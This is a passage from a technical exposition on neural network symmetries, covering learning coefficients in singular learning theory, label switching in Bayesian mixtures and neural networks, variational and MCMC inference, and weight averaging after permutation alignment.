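If the product of the weight matrices is invertible, the only redundancy comes from moving invertible matrices between layers. This accounts for exactly the parameters that the extra layers add, so λ stays at half the dimension of the function space. If the product is zero, the factors can share the loss of rank in many ways, and each additional matrix lowers λ until it reaches 27.5 at L = 10 and stays constant for larger L.

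With N inputs, M outputs, one hidden layer and a true function of zero, the learning coefficient λ also stops depending on width once the hidden layer has at least N + M units, and equals NM/2 from there on.

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Aoyagi removes the units that are dead on the data, divides the rest into groups, and treats each group as a linear network with one extra input for the biases. λ is the sum of the groups' learning coefficients. A single active unit with N inputs has N + 2 parameters, and rescaling makes one of them redundant, so the unit contributes (N + 1)/2.

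If the inputs are bounded, adding a spare ReLU unit does not raise λ, because the weights for which the unit is dead fill a region of positive volume. The extra unit therefore multiplies V(ε) by at least a constant. A spare tanh unit cannot avoid raising λ in this way, because it is exactly redundant only where the weights satisfy at least one equation.

Aoyagi's grouping treats the parts of the input space as fixed while the weights vary, which causes a problem when two units share a boundary inside the data. Let the true function be max(0, x) with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, and give two units slopes of ½ and boundaries at −δ and δ. Then K = δ³/24, so separating the boundaries adds 1/3 to the local λ. The total is 4/3, but the formula gives 1 if the two units count as one group. The coefficient of the whole two-unit model is unaffected, because the local λ is already 1 where the spare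 unit is dead.

### Do exact singularities govern finite data?

Spare units lower λ only when the network can compute the true function exactly with fewer units than it has. Dmitry Vaintrob objects in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (SLT is singular learning theory) that real data rarely come from such a function. An arbitrarily small mismatch between the target and the idealized model usually makes the optimum nonsingular. As n goes to infinity, the theory then predicts λ = p/2, apart from corrections for the architecture's built-in symmetries, so rescaling still lowers λ but spare units no longer do.

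*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* proves that its criterion has the same asymptotic expansion as the free energy even when no parameter gives the true distribution. This answers the objection that the theorems do not apply to targets outside the model. It does not answer Vaintrob's point, because the parameter closest to the true distribution will typically use every unit and be regular.

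A small mismatch takes many observations to detect, though. Suppose the true function is

0.01 tanh(x) − 0.01 tanh(2x)

instead of zero, with inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The two-unit network needs both units to compute it, so λ = 2. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this function and zero is only about 0.000003. At n = 10,000 the expected difference in total log-likelihood is 0.03 nats, and the free energy is almost the same as for zero, where λ = 2/3. The higher value takes over only when n is well above 1/0.000003, or about 340,000. An approximate singularity can thus govern a finite dataset even though it has no influence in the limit.

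This defense requires a gap between effects large enough to detect and effects small enough to ignore. Vaintrob argues that real networks often lack such a gap. The example is a linear network learning to factor a weight matrix whose singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions) follow a power law i^(−α), with α around 0.3 to 0.5. Setting the small values to zero gives a singular model, but at every n some of the discarded values are large enough to matter. According to Vaintrob, the singular model then gets even the power law for the free energy wrong.

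*Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, also by Vaintrob, criticizes the theory in a case where its assumptions do hold. A network with 128 tanh units, one input and no biases learns the zero function from normally distributed inputs. Vaintrob expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the normal distribution. The coefficients shrink so quickly that with n observations only on the order of (log n)² of them have a measurable effect. The post took λ to be 64 and concluded that the theory's prediction would appear only at astronomically large n. In a sampling experiment, the estimated learning coefficient grew roughly as (log n)², as the argument predicts, though Vaintrob warns that such sampling is unreliable.

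The value of 64 was wrong. It is the coefficient near parameters with all-zero outgoing weights and typical incoming weights, the counterpart of plane OO. The coefficient near the counterpart of II is far lower, and the formula for bounded inputs gives 5.65. Watanabe and Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student who works on singular learning theory, pointed out the mistake. In the discussion below *Learning zero*, Vaintrob accepted the correction but maintained that the finite-data problem remains.

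The trade-off behind the shopping rule supports Vaintrob here. For 128 units, the largest volume lies where the incoming weights have size about n^(−1/46). At n = 10,000 this is 0.82, which is too large for the powers in the Taylor series to differ clearly in size. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 2⁴⁶ (about 7 × 10¹³) observations. For two units the size is n^(−1/6), which is 0.22 at n = 10,000. The exact λ of a tanh network can therefore describe realistic datasets if the network is small, but may not if it is wide.

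Gerraty replied that the argument depends on λ growing with width. In wide linear networks it does not, and Gerraty cited Aoyagi's theorem for the same conclusion about ReLU networks. The amount of data required therefore need not grow exponentially. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and added that activation functions with very sparse Taylor series also have low learning coefficients.

Watanabe argues that singularities remain important in wide networks. The 2026 paper compares training all the weights with training only the outgoing weights, with the incoming weights fixed at random values. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs, 10,000 hidden tanh units and a true function of zero, the expected error is about 500,000/n if the incoming weights are fixed and at most about 13,737/n if they are trained. Training all the weights gives a smaller error because only then does the model have the singularities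 that lower λ. But the theorem assumes that n is much larger than the number of hidden units and that the target is exactly zero, so it does not establish what happens on the datasets Vaintrob has in mind.

Both sides can still use the volume V(ε) at the scale ε ≈ 1/n, whatever its limiting exponent. The usual estimator of the local coefficient at a trained parameter w* is

λ̂ = (n/log n) · (average of L_n(w) near w* − L_n(w*)),

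where the average runs over parameters sampled near w* from a flattened posterior. It measures how quickly the volume of good parameters changes at one level of loss. Vaintrob regards such estimates as well founded and useful for studying generalization, but objects to reading them as the λ of an exact singularity.

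## Label switching in mixtures and Bayesian neural networks

Reordered copies of a parameter do not change the learning coefficient λ, but they complicate many calculations with the posterior distribution. Statisticians first encountered this problem in mixture models, which have the same permutation symmetry as a hidden layer.

### Why component averages fail

A mixture model describes data from several groups when nobody has recorded which observation belongs to which group. For two normal groups with variance 1, the density is

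p(y) = π g(y − μ₁) + (1 − π) g(y − μ₂),

where g is the standard normal density and π is the share of the first group. Exchanging μ₁ and μ₂ and replacing π by 1 − π only reorders the sum. If the prior also treats the components alike, the posterior density is the same at both parameters. With k components, the posterior consists of k! equal copies, and every component has the same marginal posterior.

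Suppose the true shares are 0.3 and 0.7 and the true means are 0 and 4. With plenty of data, half the posterior mass lies near (μ₁, μ₂, π) = (0, 4, 0.3) and half near (4, 0, 0.7). The posterior means are therefore 2, 2 and 0.5. These values describe a single normal group centered at 2, whose density at y = 2 is 0.40. The true density there is 0.05, because y = 2 lies between the two groups.

This problem does not affect predictions, because we make them by averaging the density p(y) over the posterior instead of averaging the parameters. Both copies give the same density, so their relative weights in the average don't matter.

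Most software approximates the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through parameter space that visits each region in proportion to its posterior mass. When the walk jumps between copies, the component labels switch. Averages for a single component are then meaningless, as *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019) notes. If the walk never jumps, the averages are sensible, but *A Bayesian approach to functional regression* (2023) repeats Celeux, Hurn and Robert's warning that such a walk has not explored the whole posterior.

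*Computational Solutions for Bayesian Inference in Mixture Models* (2018) reports that Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of unknowns at a time, rarely switches labels. A simple fix is to permute the labels at random after each draw. According to the paper, except for the marginal likelihood, missing copies are not a primary concern if the chain explores the possible mixture densities well.

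### The log k! correction

The marginal likelihood Z is the probability whose negative logarithm is the free energy. Bayes' rule gives, for any parameter w,

log Z = log(likelihood at w) + log(prior density at w) − log(posterior density at w).

The first two terms are easy to compute, and we can estimate the third from the chain's draws. If the chain stays in one of k! separate copies, all its draws come from a region with only 1/k! of the posterior mass. The estimated posterior density is then k! times too high, and log Z is too low by log k!. The error in log Z is 0.7 for two components, 4.8 for five and 15.1 for ten, so it favors models with fewer components.

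Adding log k! corrects the estimate only if the copies are well separated and the chain visited exactly one of them. Suppose a chain for two components spends 90% of its time in one copy and 10% in the other. The estimated density in the first copy is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times too high, so the right correction is log 1.8 = 0.59, not log 2! = 0.69. The correction is smaller if the copies overlap, and disappears if they coincide.

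A safer method averages the estimated density over all k! relabellings of w. This works in all these cases if the draws would represent the posterior after random relabelling. For ten components, however, it requires 3,628,800 evaluations.

### Ordering, relabelling and summaries without labels

The simplest way to fix component averages is to require μ₁ < μ₂, which keeps one of the posterior's two symmetric copies. This works for groups centered at 0 and 4. But if both groups have mean 0 and their standard deviations are 1 and 5, ordering by the mean assigns the labels at random, and the posterior average of each component's standard deviation is about 3. Ordering also makes equal means look different. If the posterior of each mean is an independent normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation 0.5, the smaller mean averages −0.28 and the larger 0.28.

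In *Dealing with label switching in mixture models*, Stephens (2000) runs the chain without constraining the labels and relabels the draws afterwards. The method alternates between computing the summary that minimizes total loss under the current labels and giving each draw the labels that minimize its loss relative to that summary. With squared distance as the loss, the summary is the average of the draws. If the draws of the two means are (0.1, 3.9), (4.2, −0.1) and (0, 4.1), the raw averages are 1.4 and 2.6. Relabelling the second draw as (−0.1, 4.2) changes them to 0 and 4.1.

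The result depends on the choice of loss, and the two steps can stop at a local minimum. *Relabelling in Bayesian mixture models by pivotal units* (2015) describes most such procedures as complicated and computationally demanding for complex models. *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) objects that relabelling cannot recover parts of the posterior that the chain missed, and proposes sampling on a fundamental domain instead, a region that contains only one of the symmetric copies. Relabelling also leaves sign symmetries in place, which some factor models and all tanh networks have. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) shows a chain that still switches signs after relabelling.

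Another approach is to estimate only quantities that don't depend on labels, such as the probability that two given observations belong to the same group. Celeux, Hurn and Robert (2000), in *Computational and inferential difficulties with mixture posterior distributions*, use loss functions that don't depend on labels. *An Overview of Mixture Models* (2008) explains that they choose the estimate with the smallest posterior expected loss, where the loss can be, for example, the distance between two mixture densities. Jasra, Holmes and Stephens (2005) review this approach alongside ordering and relabelling. But the minimization can take a lot of computation, and many users want to know about a particular group. To estimate the mean of "the smaller group", for example, they have to decide which group that is in every draw, which again requires a labelling rule.

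### Mixtures with too many components

If the data come from fewer groups than the model has components, the copies are no longer separate. For example, if the true density is a single normal with mean 0, the two-component model can match it in three ways: the second component is empty (π = 1, μ₁ = 0, μ₂ free), the first is empty (π = 0, μ₂ = 0, μ₁ free), or the two coincide (μ₁ = μ₂ = 0, π free). Each case is a line in parameter space, and the third line connects the first two, much as duplicated tanh units connect the planes on which one unit is spare. The log k! correction does not apply here.

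Rousseau and Mengersen (2011), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, proved that the prior on the shares determines which of these descriptions the posterior concentrates on. They use a Dirichlet prior, whose density is proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power α − 1. A small α puts more prior probability on shares near zero. Let d be the number of free parameters in each component, not counting its share. Under their regularity conditions, the shares of the spare components go to zero as n grows if α < d/2. If α > d/2, at least one spare component keeps a positive share and duplicates a true one.

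A volume calculation explains the threshold. Let t be the share of the second component and δ the distance between the two means, each of which has d coordinates. For any t, the data determine the overall mean to within about n^(−1/2). A small second component also increases the variance by about tδ², which the data can detect only if it exceeds roughly n^(−1/2). So δ can be as large as n^(−1/4)/√t, which leaves a volume proportional to t^(−d/2). Multiplying by the prior density t^(α−1) gives

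t^(α − 1 − d/2).

If α < d/2, most of the mass under this curve lies at the smallest shares it covers, which are about n^(−1/2). If α > d/2, most of it lies at shares that do not shrink as n grows.

A uniform prior on the shares (α = 1) looks neutral, but its effect depends on the dimension. For normal groups with known variance in one dimension, the threshold is ½, so the prior produces duplicate components. In ten dimensions the threshold is 5, so the same prior empties the spare component.

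Both outcomes make relabelling harder. An empty component's mean ranges over the whole prior and may pass through the other groups, and duplicate components have no distinguishing features to match. For these reasons, *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) calls label switching particularly difficult to resolve in such mixtures.

### What a Gaussian prior does to a network's symmetries

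A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Under the usual prior, the weights are independent and normal with mean zero and variance τ². The prior density depends only on the sum of the squared weights, so permutations and tanh sign flips preserve it. The posterior of a tanh network therefore has the same density at all the copies counted earlier, and every hidden unit in a layer has the same marginal posterior. Because of the sign flips, the posterior mean of every weight attached to a hidden unit is zero.

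The prior breaks the sign-flip symmetry of the logistic sigmoid because the two copies of a parameter vector related by a flip can have different lengths. In the earlier example the squared lengths were 6 and 10, so with τ = 1 the posterior density at the longer copy is e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 times that at the shorter one.

The prior also breaks the rescaling symmetry. Take a ReLU unit a·max(0, bx) with ab = 2. The sum of squares a² + b² is 4 at a = b = √2, 5 at (a, b) = (2, 1) and about 40,000 at (200, 0.01), so the prior practically excludes the far ends of the curve. But the likelihood is constant along the curve, so no amount of data can narrow the posterior to the point a = b = √2. With τ = 1 and unlimited data, the probability that b lies between 1 and 2 is only about 0.7.

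Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, derive an exact consequence of rescaling for ReLU networks without biases. For each hidden unit,

E[squared length of incoming weights] − E[squared length of outgoing weights] = τ² (number of incoming weights − number of outgoing weights),

where the averages run over the posterior. To see why, rescale one unit inside the integral that defines the posterior's total mass. This substitution cannot change the integral, so its effect on volume must cancel its effect on the prior. With five inputs, one output and τ = 1, the difference is 4 whatever the data are, although the two lengths are equal at the point of highest density on each rescaling curve.

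### How copies bias variational approximations

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family, most often the mean-field family, which gives each weight an independent normal distribution. It maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the average log-likelihood under the approximation minus the approximation's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. The ELBO equals log Z minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior.

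If the approximation perfectly matches one of N separate copies, the shortfall is log N, the same as the error in the mixture calculation. The shortfall is zero if all the copies coincide. *On Symmetries in Variational Bayesian Neural Nets* (Kurle, Januschowski and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the objective favors approximations in which all units look alike. The prior is one of these, so the bias pulls the weights towards the prior and the network underfits.

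Their test network had five hidden layers of 32 units and 128 observations. The largest possible shortfall from permutations is 5 log 32! ≈ 408 nats, or 3.2 nats per observation, so the objective substantially favors leaving the units indistinguishable. But once the copies are far apart, the shortfall stays at 408 nats however well the network fits, so its influence should fade as the dataset grows. This agrees with the common observation that variational networks underfit most when the dataset is small or the model is large.

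The standard network underfitted severely in this test. It fitted well after the addition of fixed random matrices that carry each layer's input around its activation function, which makes the units distinguishable. These connections also change the model and may make it easier to train, so the improvement may not be due only to the removal of symmetry. An earlier proposal, ordering the biases, does little to solve the problem if the biases are close to zero.

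Continuous symmetries cause a similar bias. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model in which the data depend only on the average of K weights. If that average has prior variance 1 and is observed once with noise variance 0.01, its exact posterior variance is 0.0099 for every K. The best mean-field approximation gives 0.5 for K = 100 and 0.99 for K = 10,000, which is almost the prior variance. It treats the weights as independent, so it cannot represent a posterior in which each weight is uncertain but their average is known. The approximation still has the correct mean in this model.

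Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, tested when a single fitted peak settles between two copies. They fitted one normal distribution to an equal mixture of two, starting at one of them. If the two centers were less than about five standard deviations apart, the fit moved to the midpoint. For a ReLU network max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x) trained on α|x|, the copies are (w₁, w₂) = (α, −α) and (−α, α), and at the midpoint (0, 0) the network computes the zero function.

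They also prove that in a wide network with one hidden layer, the distance to the nearest reordered copy is small compared with the length of the whole parameter vector. This does not establish that the copies overlap. By their experiment, overlap depends on how that distance compares with the width of each posterior peak, which the theorem does not cover.

Their remedy is to average the approximation over all permutations. The symmetrized approximation gives the same predictions as the original, but the training objective no longer rewards overlapping copies. Each training step uses a random sample of K − 1 permutations. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using K = 20 raised accuracy from 95.43% to 95.55% for networks with 30 hidden units, and from 88.38% to 88.41% for networks with 5. The improvement grows with width, as predicted, but it is small. One reason may be that a sample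 of K copies can correct the objective by at most log K, which is 3.0 nats here, while all 30! permutations of 30 hidden units could correct it by up to log 30!, or 74.7 nats.

### Sampling without visiting every copy

Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*, argue that the number of copies does not make MCMC infeasible. A tanh layer with 128 units has about 1.3 × 10²⁵⁴ copies, but they all make the same predictions. A sampler therefore needs to find every type of function the posterior supports, but it can find each one in any copy, and the samples can stay scattered over different copies.

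Wiese and colleagues propose running many independent short chains. If there are three functionally different modes (regions of high posterior density) and a chain ends in them with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, it takes about 13 chains on average to find all three. From this average, they derive a bound of 1,274 chains for a 99% chance of success. The bound is very loose. The chance that 56 chains all miss the rarest mode is 0.92⁵⁶ ≈ 0.009, so 56 chains are enough. A more serious limitation is that both the bound and the figure of 56 depend on mode probabilities that nobody knows in advance.

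The experiments compared 1,274 chains that contributed one sample each, a single chain that contributed 1,274 samples, and an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. The table gives the average log density of test observations (higher is better) for a tanh network with three hidden layers of 16 units, on four of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | 1,274 chains | One chain | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
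| Airfoil | 0.92 | 0.72 | −2.17 |
| Concrete | 0.26 | 0.25 | −2.03 |
| Energy | 2.07 | 2.38 | −1.99 |
| Yacht | 3.31 | 0.15 | −2.18 |

Many chains did at least as well as one chain on every dataset except Energy, where the difference was smaller than the standard error. But each of the 1,274 chains ran 1,024 warm-up steps before its one sample, about 1.3 million steps in total. A single chain with the same warm-up needs only about 2,300 steps, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of independent starting points from the benefit of more computation. On several datasets the single chain did just as well, even though this network has about 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ copies.

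Wiese and colleagues also adapted relabelling to networks. For a tanh network with three hidden units, their algorithm first removes the sign flips, then clusters the units' weights and assigns one cluster to each unit. This reduced a complicated posterior to a single peak on one synthetic dataset. On another, three peaks remained, each giving a different type of function. An approximation around one peak would be adequate for the first dataset but would miss two of the three types of function for the second.

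### Spare ReLU units under a Gaussian prior

Adding units multiplies the copies but can also join them, as in overfitted mixtures. ReLU units split especially easily under a Gaussian prior. Kobialka and colleagues consider a network without biases in which several units duplicate one unit of a smaller network. Each duplicate has the original incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by √ρ, where the shares ρ add up to 1. Its contribution to the output and the squared length of its weights are therefore both ρ times the original. Added over the duplicates, both equal the original values, so neither the function nor the prior density changes.

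For example, splitting the ReLU unit (a, b) = (2, 2) into two units (√2, √2) leaves the sum of squares at 8. For a tanh unit, only the outgoing weight can be split, so (2, 2) becomes two units (1, 2) and the sum rises to 10. With τ = 1, this increase multiplies the prior density by e^(−1) ≈ 0.37.

With L inputs and one output, each unit has L + 1 weights. Kobialka and colleagues show that the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter (L + 1)/2 for a fixed assignment of duplicates to original units. For two duplicates and L = 5, each share has mean ½ and standard deviation 0.19. For L = 100, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the two shares are usually almost equal.

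The derivation is less secure than it appears from the formula. On the exact set of split networks, the parameter is ½ for every L. The larger value comes from measuring volume in a neighborhood of that set that is wider around larger duplicates, which in effect allows every duplicate the same angle of deviation. With a neighborhood of constant width, the parameter would stay at ½.

Simulations do support the larger value in one setting. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, generated data from a ReLU network with five inputs and five hidden units, and sampled posteriors for widths of up to 40 with up to 16,384 observations. The shares closely followed the Dirichlet law with parameter 3. However, the shares of squared length among units drawn independently from the Gaussian prior also follow exactly this distribution, so the match may mean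 only that the data barely constrain how duplicates divide their weight. All the simulations also used five inputs, so they do not test how the parameter depends on L.

Rügamer also concludes that if the network has no spare units, the posterior shrinks to one point for each ordering of the units as the amount of data grows. This is true of the parameters with the smallest squared weights. But under a fixed Gaussian prior, the posterior remains spread along each rescaling curve, as in the example of the unit with ab = 2.

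### Do wider networks have simpler posteriors?

Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million posterior samples, from 10,000 independent chains, for a network with four hidden layers of 16 units. They plotted the joint distributions of pairs of weights. For the three-unit architecture of Wiese and colleagues, the plots show distinct symmetric patterns with gaps between them. In the larger networks, most plots for the middle layers show one smooth cloud that resembles the prior, while those for the first and last layers have more distinctive shapes.

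The linear network f(x) = Σ a_i b_i x shows how the posterior changes with width. If the data fix the slope at 1, the weights of a one-unit network must satisfy ab = 1, which is a hyperbola with two separate branches. With h units, the data constrain only the sum of the products a_i b_i, and the covariance of a_i and b_i is 1/h. At h = 100, each pair of weights is distributed almost as it would be without data.

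These plots do not prove that the full posterior is connected. By the same symmetry as in mixtures, the distribution of one unit's weights pools the weights of all the units in its layer, so a posterior made of isolated copies would also produce a smooth cloud if the layer had enough different units. The theorem that one spare unit joins all the reordered copies is a separate reason to expect connections, but it shows only that a path exists, and a sampler may not follow it. In Rügamer's simulations, chains switched between orderings less than once per run on average, even in networks with many spare units.

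Width can also help a sampler by making it less likely that all the units are off, which leaves the likelihood with no gradient to follow. If a network has one positive input and h ReLU units without biases, random incoming weights turn all the units off with probability 2^(−h). This probability is 12.5% for three units and 0.0015% for 16.

Predictive performance is more direct evidence that sampling is practical. In Kobialka and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the predictive distribution levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains and rose only slowly up to 10,000. On the airfoil data, ten chains reached an average log predictive density of 0.77, compared with 0.03 for an ensemble of 125 trained networks that took about the same computing time. These results show that good prediction does not require visiting a sizable fraction of the copies.

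Levelling off does not prove convergence, since all the chains could miss the same functions. The experiments also cover only small networks, and the largest, an image classifier, had about 76,000 weights. They show that symmetry alone does not make sampling hopeless, but not how well sampling works when the posterior contains many functionally different modes. Symmetry still hinders calculations that use the weights directly, such as estimating the marginal likelihood or checking convergence by comparing the weights of different chains.

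## Do trained networks differ only by symmetry?

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points usually end up with very different weights, even if they perform equally well. Some of this difference is only in the order of the hidden units, because ordinary training doesn't determine which unit learns which feature. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that once the hidden units of wide networks are suitably reordered, a straight line of low loss should connect most solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds, so their weights can be averaged.

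### Loss barriers and unit matching

For two parameters v and w, the loss barrier is the largest value of

L(tv + (1 − t)w) − tL(v) − (1 − t)L(w), for t between 0 and 1,

where L is the loss. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero. Many experiments measure it only at the midpoint, t = ½.

Take the earlier example network and suppose that a second training run gives similar units in the opposite order:

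w = (2, 1, 1, −1, 3, −2, 0.5),

v = (−0.9, 3.1, −2.1, 2.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.5).

At x = 0, the two networks output 2.99 and 3.05, but the network with the averaged weights outputs −0.01. If the target is 3, the squared error is below 0.01 at both ends of the line between the two networks' weights and about 9 at its midpoint.

To match the units, we can compare their weights (a, b, c) by dot products:

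| | Unit 1 of v | Unit 2 of v |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 of w | −0.8 | 6.2 |
| Unit 2 of w | 14.4 | −1.6 |

Keeping the order gives a total of −0.8 − 1.6 = −2.4, and swapping the units of v gives 6.2 + 14.4 = 20.6. A larger total means a smaller distance between the parameters, so we swap. The averaged network then outputs 3.02.

With h units, the task is to choose one entry from each row and column of the h × h matrix so that the total is as large as possible. Fast algorithms solve this assignment problem without trying all h! orders. In a deep network, however, the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbors. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) proves that finding the best orders for all layers together is NP-hard when there are two or more hidden layers. Its weight-matching algorithm solves the assignment problem for one layer at a time, with the others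 fixed, until nothing changes. A second method matches units whose outputs on the training data are similar, so each layer can be matched independently. A third, which searches for the permutation that minimizes the loss at the midpoint between the two networks, gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

### Early successes and failures

Entezari and colleagues searched for permutations with simulated annealing. They reached zero barrier for some small networks on MNIST but made no progress on the deep image networks VGG and ResNet. They also ran the search on randomly permuted copies of a single trained network, where a permutation that removes the barrier exists by construction. The search failed there too, so its failure on independently trained networks is not evidence against the conjecture.

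Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers between permuted copies were similar to those between independently trained networks. This supports the conjecture only indirectly, because unrelated solutions can also have high barriers between them. Entezari and colleagues also proved a version of the conjecture for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights. With h hidden units and d inputs, the error in their bound shrinks roughly as h^(−1/(2d+4)). For ten inputs, halving the error requires 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as many hidden units.

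Ainsworth and colleagues reached zero barrier on MNIST with all three matching methods. They also found the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The networks had to be about 32 times the standard width for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. They also constructed good solutions that no permutation connects by a low-loss line, so the conjecture depends on which solutions training finds.

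Most of these experiments choose a new permutation for each pair of networks, so they test a weaker claim than the formal conjecture. The conjecture assigns each solution a single permutation that connects it to all the other solutions, which stay unpermuted. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that if the conjecture holds, any two unpermuted solutions would be connected by a path of two straight segments that meet at a permuted third solution.

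*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, by Zhan, Li and Wu, studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from the outputs of another network. As width grows, the barrier that remains after permutation falls, rises and falls again, a pattern called double descent.

### Wide networks without alignment

A low barrier between wide networks may not depend on alignment. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged independently trained networks at 16 to 32 times their standard width. Before measuring the loss, they rescaled each network's final scores by one number, chosen on part of the test data.

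| Network and dataset | Barrier without permutation | Barrier with weight matching | Accuracy lost without permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.013 | −0.003 | 0.5 points |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 0.056 | 0.155 | 2.5 points |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0.066 | 0.177 | 1.3 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.087 | 0.173 | 2.7 points |

The barrier was lower without matching in three of the four cases, but the results varied considerably between runs. Randomly permuting the units before averaging also left accuracy high.

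A small example shows how this can happen. Writing [z]₊ for max(0, z), the networks

f(x) = [x₁ − x₂]₊ + [x₂ − x₁]₊ and g(x) = [x₁ + x₂]₊ − 2[x₁ + x₂ − 1]₊

both solve the exclusive-or problem: for inputs of 0 and 1, they output 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are equal. But they are different functions. At (½, ½), f is 0 and g is 1. If we average their weights as two-unit networks, the mean squared error over the four inputs is 0.53 in either order.

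Now suppose each network has four hidden units, with f using the first two, g using the last two, and all other weights set to zero. Averaging the two networks halves every weight, so each unit contributes a quarter as much and the averaged network computes (f + g)/4. This is half the correct output on the four inputs, so doubling it gives a perfect fit. The extra width removes the barrier, up to this rescaling, without any matching of units.

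Ito and colleagues find that wide trained networks behave approximately this way. At layer l, the output of the averaged network is close to (½)^l times the sum of the two original outputs. Its final scores are therefore a scaled-down version of the ensemble's, which are the average of the two networks' scores. The scaling does not change the predicted class, and the calibration step corrects its effect on the loss. But width alone is not enough. When they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the rank of the weight matrices rose and the effect disappeared.

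### Low loss and equal functions

Networks along a low-loss line all perform well on the data, but they may compute different functions, as in the exclusive-or example. Theiss and colleagues found that training can also produce such differences. Gradient descent led their two-unit ReLU networks to six distinct solutions of exclusive-or, in two families that compute different functions.

An experiment by Ainsworth and colleagues shows the same thing in larger networks. They split CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so that one ResNet was trained on 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50, and a second ResNet was trained on the remaining images. After weight matching, a network made by averaging their weights had a lower test loss than either original. An ensemble of the two originals had an even lower loss. The two networks must therefore have computed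 different functions, because otherwise the ensemble would have had the same loss as each of them.

Networks that compute the same function can have a loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. The ReLU units 2[x/2]₊ and ½[2x]₊ both compute [x]₊, but averaging their weights gives 1.25[1.25x]₊ = 1.5625[x]₊. Permuting units cannot remove this barrier, because the two units differ by a rescaling.

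### Alignment beyond permutation

Entezari and colleagues left rescaling out of their conjecture because stochastic gradient descent tends to balance the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit. In 2026, Deng and colleagues tested whether rescaling still matters. They trained convolutional networks on separate sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared averaging them without alignment, after rescaling only, after permutation only, and after both.

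Two networks had a clear barrier between them without alignment and with rescaling alone. Permutation alone removed it at all 21 points checked along the line. Adding rescaling to permutation lowered the midpoint's test loss further in all five repetitions. Rescaling also clearly helped for averages of five and ten networks.

One experiment on MNIST averaged up to 200 fully connected networks, each trained on only 50 images. Without permutation, the averaged network's test loss was mostly near 2.30, the value for guessing among ten classes. With permutation, its loss was lower than a typical individual network's but higher than that of one network trained on all the images. Rescaling made little difference. Each network received a single permutation that had to align it with all the others, so this is a stronger test than aligning pairs.

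In linear networks, permutations can connect otherwise separate solutions, although not by straight lines. Suppose that all layers have the same width and the weight matrices must multiply to a fixed invertible matrix. With one hidden layer, the solutions form two disconnected pieces, one where the first matrix has a positive determinant and one where it has a negative determinant. Swapping two hidden units reverses this sign. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this fact to prove that permutations connect all solutions, at any depth, if the layers have at least two units.

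Transformers need more general alignments than permutations because attention has continuous matrix symmetries. For example, negating all of a head's query and key weights leaves every attention score unchanged. But averaging the original and negated weights gives zero, so the averaged head attends equally to every token. Reordering the head's coordinates generally cannot undo the negation. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Theus and colleagues that aligns transformers with a richer family of transformations.

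### Removing symmetries from the architecture

If permutation symmetry causes the barriers, networks without it should not need alignment. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* with two modified architectures. The W-asymmetric architecture fixes some of each unit's incoming weights at random values, in different positions for different units. The σ-asymmetric architecture multiplies each unit's input by a sigmoid of a fixed random combination of all the inputs in its layer. They compared pairs of networks that shared the same fixed values but were trained independently.

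The table gives the rise in test loss at the midpoint, averaged over at least five pairs. The "Matched" column shows standard networks aligned using the methods of *Git Re-Basin*.

| Network and dataset | Standard | Matched | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | about 0 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
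| Graph network, ogbn-arXiv | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

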